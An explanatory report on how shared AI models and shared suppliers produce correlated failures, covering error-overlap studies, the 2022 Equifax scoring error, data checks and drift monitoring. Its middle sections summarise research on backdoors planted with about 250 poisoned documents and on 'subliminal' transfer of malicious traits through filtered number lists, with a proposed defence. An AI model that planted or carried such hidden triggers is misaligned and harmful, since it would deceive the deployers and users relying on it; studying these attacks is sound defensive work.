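Random choice is an odd standard for hiring, though, because careful human recruiters would also turn down the same unsuitable people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 20% may have been poor fits for the job, so the simulation doesn't measure how many people were wrongly shut out.

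The first simulation also gave every firm a fixed number of interviews. In a second simulation, each firm had one post to fill, and if its first choice went elsewhere it made another offer. Here a shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because the favourites received many offers and could choose between them. Sending out more applications also mattered less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model.

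The firms hired the best people when each used one of the latest models, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models. An employer therefore has little reason of its own to pick an unusual model for the sake of variety, because it would be using a less accurate model, and the benefit would go mostly to applicants whom other firms had rejected.

### When the wrong answer is tempting

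The 13% and 33% that Kim and colleagues used for comparison assume that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. On real questions, some wrong answers are usually more plausible than others. If a question has three wrong answers, and one attracts 75% of all mistakes while the other two attract 12.5% each, two models that both get the question wrong independently will choose the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or about 59%. That is almost exactly the agreement on HELM, and it doesn't require the models to share any parts. Kim and colleagues mention this limitation of their comparison.

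Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much it matters on the same two leaderboards. (Garg worked on both studies.) They used a technique from exam research that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every answer choice as a separate item to account for tempting answers as well as hard questions. Most of the excess agreement then shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

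The analysis could miss similarities among the models because it has to infer each question's difficulty from their answers. If all the models in the sample miss a question because they share a flaw, the analysis treats the question as hard and doesn't detect the flaw. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest. When they ran the analysis on OpenAI's models alone, which probably have a good deal in common, they again found almost no excess agreement. It appeared only as they added models from other companies.

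Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right for HELM. But in the Hugging Face data, which included a wider range of developers, models fell into two groups that matched their origins better than their strengths in particular subjects. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

The format of the questions can also distort the results. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, though this depended mainly on one small model. Multiple choice can also hide shared failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess correctly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested models on graduate-level science questions without answer options, and all the models failed the same 12.7% of them,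 a much larger overlap than on the multiple-choice version.

The cause of a shared mistake affects what a lender should do, though it makes little difference to the nurse whom every lender refuses. If the models share a flaw from a common source, a model with a different origin may get her case right. But if any system given only three months of bank statements would mistake weekly wages for irregular income, another model will probably make the same mistake, and the lender would do better to ask for her employment contract.

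### Does it matter who built the model?

Several 2026 studies compare models from the same provider or family with models from different ones. They seem to disagree about whether the difference matters, partly because they measure different things.

| Study and measure | Same provider or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, correlation of errors, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
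| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, correlation of errors, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, both accept the same false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |

The figures from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* cover 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. The last two rows come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), in which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana studied 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They trained simple classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true, then counted how often the classifiers for two models both accepted a false claim.

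A change of family clearly lowered the correlation in their data, but it hardly reduced the number of shared mistakes. The correlation affects only the covariance term in the chance of a joint failure. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while choosing models that accept only 15% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. Switching to a model from another family may help even less in practice, because that model may also be less accurate. With a second type of classifier, Gorbett and colleagues found that shared mistakes were slightly more common across families (8.9%)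 than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a deployer would learn much more by testing the two models it intends to use than by checking who made them.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not detectably more alike in their errors than other models. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 models worth fewer than two independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. But the main comparison involved only 15 models, with few pairs from any one family, so it could easily have missed a family difference as small as those in the table.

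*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human figures come from earlier research, and a set of questions with more surprising outcomes would raise the correlation among any forecasters. The three models are also well behind today's best. Even so, the result is evidence against treating models from three rival providers as three independent opinions.

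Models in the same "family" also have more in common in some samples than in others. The Hugging Face leaderboard consists largely of open-weight models, many of them adapted from one another, so models with a shared origin there can share components. Two models from one provider may have much less in common if they were trained years apart, and two models from different companies may be near copies, like text-unicorn and palmyra. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that the number of providers or families is therefore a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. To account for wrong answers that attract many models, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair would agree by chance. Pairs whose writing was more similar in structure also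 shared more wrong answers, though the association was modest. Their method can identify unusually similar pairs, but it would treat a mistake common to all 38 models as chance agreement.

On balance, the evidence suggests that models from different providers make many of the same mistakes, and that sharing a provider makes identical mistakes somewhat more likely. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* still found an excess of joint failures even when the analysis included only one model per provider.

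But all these studies test fixed models on fixed questions, so they leave out failures from updates, bugs and outages, which depend most on the provider. The GPT-4o update and Anthropic's six weeks of bugs would not have affected a rival's model.

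## Can data quality checks stop a fault that comes from a shared supplier?

A lender can inspect only what its suppliers send it, not the software at its credit bureau or most of the text that trained its foundation model. Data quality checks are good at catching visibly broken data, but many of a supplier's errors look like ordinary data.

### What the checks test

Suppose the invented lender gets a file from its credit bureau every morning, with one row per applicant. The simplest checks need nothing but the file:

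- Format checks confirm that every column is there and holds the right kind of value, so that a date is a date and a score is a whole number.
- Range checks compare each value with fixed limits.
- Missing-value checks count the blanks, which may be harmless in one column and fatal in another.
- Duplicate checks search for an applicant or a debt that appears twice.

Two other checks need outside information. The lender can compare the file with a reference sample, an older batch that it trusts, to see whether the averages and proportions are similar. If the data include labels (the answers a model learns from, such as "repaid" or "defaulted"), staff can look up a few dozen cases by hand to see whether the labels are right.

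Great Expectations, an open-source Python library, is a widely used tool for writing such rules. Most US credit scores run from 300 to 850, and a rule that enforces this takes one line:

`ExpectColumnValuesToBeBetween(column="credit_score", min_value=300, max_value=850)`

If a score of 8,500 arrives, the rule fails and the report lists the value. The lender can also add the setting `mostly=0.99`, which lets the file pass if at least 99% of the scores are within the limits.

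Rules like this take little effort to run, and they can stop shared faults as well as local ones. If the bureau sends 30 lenders a file with an empty score column, all 30 can reject it that morning without knowing about each other. But the rule can't catch a wrong score that looks valid, such as 640 when the correct score was 665.

### The Equifax error of 2022

On 17 March 2022, Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. After the change, some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued after an investigation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. This corrupted some of the attributes, the figures that software derives from a credit report and feeds into a scoring model. The corrupted attributes included the number of credit enquiries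 in the past month and the age of the oldest account, according to an industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022).

Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, partly fixed the error on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state. The settlement refers to "unexpected score values" but does not record whether Equifax's staff or a customer noticed them first. National Mortgage Professional reported on 27 May that Equifax had first notified lenders about a week earlier, roughly six weeks after the repair.

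The published numbers of people affected differ mainly because the sources counted different things. That August, Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people had a score that shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB, using Equifax's own analysis, counted only scores that were too low and reported that more than 600,000 people had lost at least 10 points and 139,000 had lost at least 25. The largest figure, about 4 million, is the number of people covered by a class action that Equifax agreed to settle for $100 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). That group includes anyone for whom Equifax reported a changed score or attribute, however small the change.

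A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Equifax denies liability. It is still unclear how many people lost a loan or paid more for one, and the CFPB says only that thousands may have received less favourable terms.

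The error could also cascade beyond Equifax's own scores. Equifax sold some of the wrong attributes separately, and the CFPB notes that scores other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. A lender that ignored Equifax's score and ran its own model correctly on those attributes could still have misjudged the applicant.

### Why a lender's checks could pass the wrong scores

The wrong scores were whole numbers within the normal range, and the error created no blanks or duplicate rows. Format, range, missing-value and duplicate checks would all have passed them.

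Comparison with a reference sample might seem more promising, because it tests the whole batch. But Equifax told resellers that about 88% of mortgage scores from the affected server were unchanged, according to National Mortgage Professional's source. Fewer than 9% had changed by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Suppose the true shares were as high as 9%, 3% and 1%, and that every affected score was too low, by 5, 15 and 30 points in the three groups. The average score would then have fallen by

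0.09 × 5 + 0.03 × 15 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.2 points

Suppose that applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 80 points and that the lender buys 400 scores a day, or about 9,000 over the three weeks. The average of 9,000 scores typically varies by 80/√9,000, or about 0.8 points, by chance, so a fall of 1.2 points would not look unusual.

Equifax had far more data. Mortgage lenders alone requested an estimated 2.5 million scores in those three weeks, according to The Real Deal's *Equifax error might have harmed or helped mortgage applicants* (2022). An average of that many scores varies by chance by only about 0.05 points, so the same fall would have been 24 times that. The real change in the average was probably smaller, since some scores rose by more than 20 points and others fell, as Money's *Credit Score Snafu* reports. Even so, Equifax could have learned a lot from a comparison that was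 nearly useless to a single lender.

Another weakness of a reference sample is that it usually comes from the same supplier. A sample from February 2022 would have been free of the March error, but a lender that replaced its sample every week would soon have been comparing wrong scores with other wrong scores.

Comparing new data with an older reference sample can miss an error that is already in the sample. In March 2022, Equifax made a separate coding mistake that duplicated certain disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. While removing them, it found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since at least January 2020, according to the CFPB. A lender comparing new files with a sample from 2021 could have had duplicates in both. A simple duplicate check would have worked better here because it needs no sample, though it might miss two entries for the same debt that differ slightly.

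### What a second source adds

A stricter rule might have caught the fixed date. Equifax says the error did not change the information in its credit reports, so a lender that bought both the report and the attributes could have recalculated the age of the oldest account from the report and compared it with the attribute. The lender could not have recalculated the score, because the scoring formulas are trade secrets.

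Mortgage lenders were better protected than most because they normally look at scores from all three bureaus and typically use the middle one. The Real Deal notes that looking at all three would have muted the effect of bad numbers from one bureau. If an applicant's true scores are 690, 700 and 705, and Equifax reports the 700 as 675, the middle score falls from 700 to 690. That is an error of 10 points, compared with 25 for a lender that bought only Equifax's score.

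Comparing scores from three bureaus could also have helped a lender find the fault. One person's scores from different bureaus are usually fairly close, so the gap between them varies much less than the scores do. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 1.2 points in the average gap would be three times the standard error after 2,500 applicants. The invented lender gets that many applicants in about six days, whereas three weeks of data from one bureau were inconclusive.

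Comparing scores between credit bureaus only works as a check if the bureaus' sources are independent. Equifax's suppliers included a vendor of public bankruptcy records, and the CFPB found that Equifax had not meaningfully audited, monitored or tested that vendor's data. If two bureaus bought the same faulty record, both their scores could be wrong and the gap between them might not change.

### Wrong answers in the data

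Labels are harder to check than scores, because finding a wrong label often requires someone to work out the right answer. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for mistakes in ten test sets that researchers use to compare models. Their software flagged examples where a model confidently predicted a different label, and paid reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged errors in the datasets they checked.

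Northcutt and colleagues estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the datasets they studied, and at least 6% were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a famous collection of photographs. These figures are minimums because the software could not flag mistakes that the model had learned to repeat. If 3.3% of labels are wrong, a spot check of 50 labels has a 19% chance of finding no mistakes.

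These errors could affect which model a developer chose. On the corrected labels, a smaller image model overtook a larger one once the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by about 6%. Many developers used the same test sets, so they could all have favoured the wrong model.

Data problems can also take a long time to appear. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as healthcare and farming in India, the US, and East and West Africa. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data caused problems downstream, and 45% had experienced two or more in one project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, usually after the system was in use.

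The interviews cannot measure how common such problems are across the industry, and both studies predate the wide use of foundation models. But many of the builders Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed could at least trace how their data had been collected, whereas a deployer that rents a foundation model usually cannot examine any of the training data.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning means deliberately planting harmful examples in training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

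They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Here, the model would produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

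A spot check would almost certainly miss something so rare. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the largest models trained on about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have had only a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter can read everything and might well remove obvious gibberish, but it would be less likely to catch a backdoor that used sensible text.

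A deployer is even less likely to find the fault, because it does not see the training documents and the model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. Every deployer could test the model carefully, approve it and end up with the same backdoor.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that providers normally do afterwards. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also small by the standards of 2026. The study shows that a huge dataset doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison, but it doesn't show that anyone could poison a finished commercial model with 250 documents.

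The same pattern held for fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model with a smaller set of examples. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. A supplier that sold one contaminated set to many deployers could therefore affect all of them, even those that added a lot of good data of their own.

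### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Even a perfect filter for harmful content might not stop a fault that comes from a shared supplier. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

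They also used a teacher that an earlier round of training had made malicious. The filter also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time. Neither a format check nor a person reading every line would catch the problem in this data.

In the original experiments, the effect generally failed to appear when the teacher and student had different base models. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it also depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, a common method that uses relatively little compute, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of extra parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

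The test context also had to match the training context. Nief and colleagues gave one student model a hidden preference for wolves. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none.

Nief and colleagues therefore call the effect fragile and an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. That is a fair description of their results, but it may be less reassuring for deployers than it sounds. Many companies use LoRA because it is cheap, and a company might well keep the same standing instructions in training and in use. If a supplier generates practice conversations with a popular model and sells them to companies fine-tuning that same model, the buyers could meet all the known conditions for the effect without realising it.

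*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that works during training. The researchers measured how much more likely a model was to produce the teacher's lists when given the malicious instructions than when given neutral ones. These small differences accumulated over many training steps and pushed the student towards the trait. The defence penalises movement in that direction, and it reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

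The defence requires measuring the trait, so it can suppress only traits that somebody already suspects. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between different models, which agrees with the original study. However, they cite other work in which traits did pass between model families through filtered records of AI agents' actions, so a deployer can't assume that data is safe just because it came from a different model.

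### Models that train on other models' output

The same data can carry ordinary mistakes from one model to another. Text from popular models now appears all over the web, and providers collect some of it to train their next models. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when this continues for several generations of models.

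Researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text became steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

Rare patterns disappear first. Suppose one record in 1,000 describes a weekly-paid worker with an unusual but sound credit history, and each generation of models trains on 1,000 records from the previous one. The next dataset has a 37% chance of containing no such record. If that happens, no later model can learn the pattern. Every remaining record may still look normal, so checking records individually would not reveal the loss.

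Critics replied that developers do not normally throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the original human data. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations n. If each generation adds an equal amount to the pool, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, and its noise adds just 1/n² to the error. The total is then

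1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however long the process continues. Their experiments with models of text, images and molecules also showed no collapse when the data accumulated. Shumailov and colleagues had found something similar, since keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller.

So complete collapse seems avoidable as long as developers keep enough human data, but synthetic data may still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proved that, in some simple models, even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving performance. And the π²/6 result is about random errors, not consistent ones. If a popular model regularly describes weekly wages as irregular income, models from several providers could learn that mistake from its text. This is one possible source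 of the shared errors that researchers have measured.

### A compromised package

A supplier can also deliver a fault in software, which data quality checks do not cover. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program call models from many providers in the same way, so a company might adopt it to avoid depending on one provider. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. The added code collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

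PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours. The attack was discovered partly by luck, when a mistake in the malicious code made a developer's computer run out of memory. The developer had not chosen to install LiteLLM; it had been installed as a component of another tool. LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the maintainers ran when preparing new releases.

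A company with two model providers and excellent data checks could still have used LiteLLM without knowing it. Installing only versions it had already reviewed would have protected it, unless its review had missed the fault. But once one developer had published the problem, every other user could check their version against a public list of faulty ones. The lenders that bought Equifax's scores had no such list until weeks after the error.

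### Records of origin and the supplier's own tests

A record of origin shows where data came from, when it arrived and which software processed it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend this record to link the source data to the AI system's decision and its effects. The invented lender would store each score with the bureau, the server, the time of calculation and the decision that the score influenced.

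Such a record would not have shown that Equifax's scores were wrong. It would have helped after the warning, when a lender needed to find the affected loans. On 2 June 2022 Freddie Mac (2022), which buys mortgages from lenders, reminded them that they had to report corrected scores, and noted that the error might have affected about 12% of Equifax's credit reports from the period. A lender with good records could list the relevant loans in minutes, while one that had saved only the final score might have to search its files by hand. Records would also give investigators a lead if somebody compared several lenders' complaints and found that they all involved the same server in the same week. Dependency maps serve a similar purpose across organisations.

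But data and software can come from the correct source and still be faulty. The malicious versions of LiteLLM came from its genuine page on PyPI, and the wrong credit scores came from Equifax itself.

The supplier can run a much stronger test because it has both the old software and the new. It can process the same files with each version and compare the two results for each file. Normal variation between applicants then can't hide a small change in the average. If a person's score falls by 25 points on an unchanged file, the new software must have caused the drop.

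Equifax made a comparison like this only after the error. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), it compared the scores it had reported with simulated scores from the corrected code, and the settlement uses the result to decide who is eligible for payment. A similar comparison before 17 March would probably have exposed the fault before any lender received a wrong score, if Equifax had run it on the code it was about to release. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into the live system, and a test of a different version would have missed that.

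The Pennsylvania Attorney General now requires Equifax to review and test changes that Equifax could reasonably expect to harm consumers' credit scores before releasing them. The requirement doesn't cover changes that seem unrelated to scores, so a safer rule would be to test every change before release.

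## Does drift monitoring notice a fault that every deployer shares?

After a supplier releases a faulty change, a deployer's next chance to notice it is drift monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats the two families of monitor as two kinds of statistical test. One compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period, and can run on the day the data arrive. The other tracks how often the model is right, so it can run only once the true outcomes are known.

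### The population stability index

Lenders rely heavily on the first family because loans take so long to go wrong. If a bank defines default as three missed payments within 12 months, it must wait a year to find out whether its predictions were right, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. In the meantime, it can check whether today's applicants still resemble those in the data used to build the model.

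The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into groups, called bins, and compares each bin's expected share e, from the reference period, with its actual share a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

The index is zero if no share has changed, and any change in a share increases it.

Suppose 50% of the invented lender's applicants normally have steady income, 30% have variable income and 20% have irregular income. The provider's faulty update then moves one applicant in ten from the steady group to the irregular group, so the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%:

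(0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.3) ln(0.3/0.3) + (0.3 − 0.2) ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06

*A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a common rule of thumb in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. The lender would get no alarm, although the software was misjudging a tenth of its applicants. The update would have to move about 13% of applicants for the value to reach 0.1, and about 20% for it to reach 0.25.

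Lenders facing the same shift can also get different results, because each sees a different sample of applicants. The 2022 study simulated a shift for which the index averaged above 0.25, but it was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the samples. At that rate, about eight of 30 lenders would not have detected a substantial change.

A rise in the index doesn't reveal its cause. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new credit company that checks everybody's records for marketing. Each check adds an enquiry to a person's file, and a model that treats enquiries as a sign of risk then gives everyone a lower score, although nobody has become riskier. Every lender with such a model could get the same alarm.

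### When only the outcomes change

Now suppose that borrowers start losing their jobs a few months after taking out their loans, and the default rate triples. The applications look the same as before, so every a equals its e and the index is zero. The index for the model's scores is also zero, because the same inputs produce the same scores.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrates this on 1.37 million loans from the US company Lending Club. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and ran four monitors of its inputs and scores on the next ten years of loans. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans did not change any monitor's reading in any year. This result was guaranteed because none of the monitors used outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the theory.

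The same experiment showed the opposite problem. Lending Club's real applicants changed so much that the index for the inputs passed 0.5 in the first year, and the combined alarm stayed at its highest severity level from 2011 onwards, so it couldn't warn staff of a new fault. Solozobov acknowledges that a real lender would normally have updated the model long before then.

Tracking outcomes would eventually reveal the tripled default rate, if the lender chose the right measure. If every borrower's risk triples, the model still ranks safer borrowers above riskier ones, so a measure of how well it ranks them does not change. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a lender that reports only such a measure can understate a real change in risk. The invented lender automatically approves anyone whose estimated chance of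 default is below 4%, so it would still approve an applicant with an estimate of 3%, whose true chance of default would now be 9%.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

According to Solozobov, true outcomes take 30 to 180 days to emerge in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examines how such delays affect monitoring, using a simulated mental-health model. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors of its 22 inputs gave no reliable signal. When outcomes were available instantly, an alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months or years, it never went off before the simulation ended.

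More deployers do not shorten this wait, because they are all waiting for the same kind of loan to default. In the meantime, some software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates are typically too high when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, which is when a lender most needs them.

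Other outcomes are never observed. Lenders see whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out. The invented lender will therefore have no record that the weekly-paid nurse would have repaid her loan. Suppose this lender normally approves 200 people a day, of whom 2% default, and the faulty update makes it wrongly refuse 20 of them. If those 20 were typical, 2% of the remaining 180 will default, so the default rate in the lender's records will not change.

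Researchers have developed ways to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) recommends using a different type of model for this to reduce the risk of repeating the original model's bias. That would not help much here, because the second model would receive the same wrong income figures. Lending to a random sample of applicants the software would refuse would be a more reliable test, but it costs money and still takes a year or more.

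### The Epic sepsis model

A monitor that compares the present with the past cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start, and neither can a data check against an old sample. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record-keeping software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

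Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. Its area under the curve (AUC), a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

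Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its predictions may sometimes have reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of infection.

None of this was drift, so a hospital that compared one month's alerts with the previous month's might have found nothing unusual. Tracking accuracy could have exposed the problem, but a hospital that used Epic's billing-code definition of sepsis might have reproduced Epic's flattering figures. One hospital's test also could not establish how accurate the model was at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model gave AUCs from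 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. When they set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

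### COVID-19 as a common shock

The pandemic changed the patients in many hospitals at about the same time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the original Epic model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

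Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The wider pattern became clear when the researchers compared the records of all 24 hospitals. A small hospital could easily have missed it, because the change varied more among smaller hospitals. The study did not measure whether the alerts became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and their remaining patients were sicker, so some increase in alerts was to be expected.

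*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to test a detector that doesn't need outcome data. The detector found no shift when it treated the pandemic as one period, but it flagged April 2020 when it examined 14 days at a time. It also flagged changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the monitored model became less accurate for some groups of patients after those changes. It detected no shift when two other hospitals upgraded a different blood test.

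*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which of more than 5 million patients will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. The study found no significant drift before the pandemic, but between the 2016 and 2020 scores, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3% and the number of patients wrongly flagged as high-risk rose by 18,288.

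Overall accuracy would not have shown the change, because it was 89.87% in both years. The model found fewer of the patients who became seriously ill, but it also had more healthy patients to classify correctly. The fall in precision could also be misread, because the share of patients who died or went into hospital dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. That alone would have reduced precision to about 15%, even if the model had distinguished the two groups equally well.

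### When a provider changes the model without notice

A provider can also change a rented language model without telling its customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested a cheap way to detect such changes. They sent a model the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, but a lasting change in their averages suggests that the provider has altered the model or the system that runs it.

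The method distinguished 290 deliberately altered copies of small models from the originals with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 and 0.670 for two alternatives. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while the alternatives would cost $332 and $146.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of these changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details. No changes were confirmed, so the false-alarm rate in real use is unknown.

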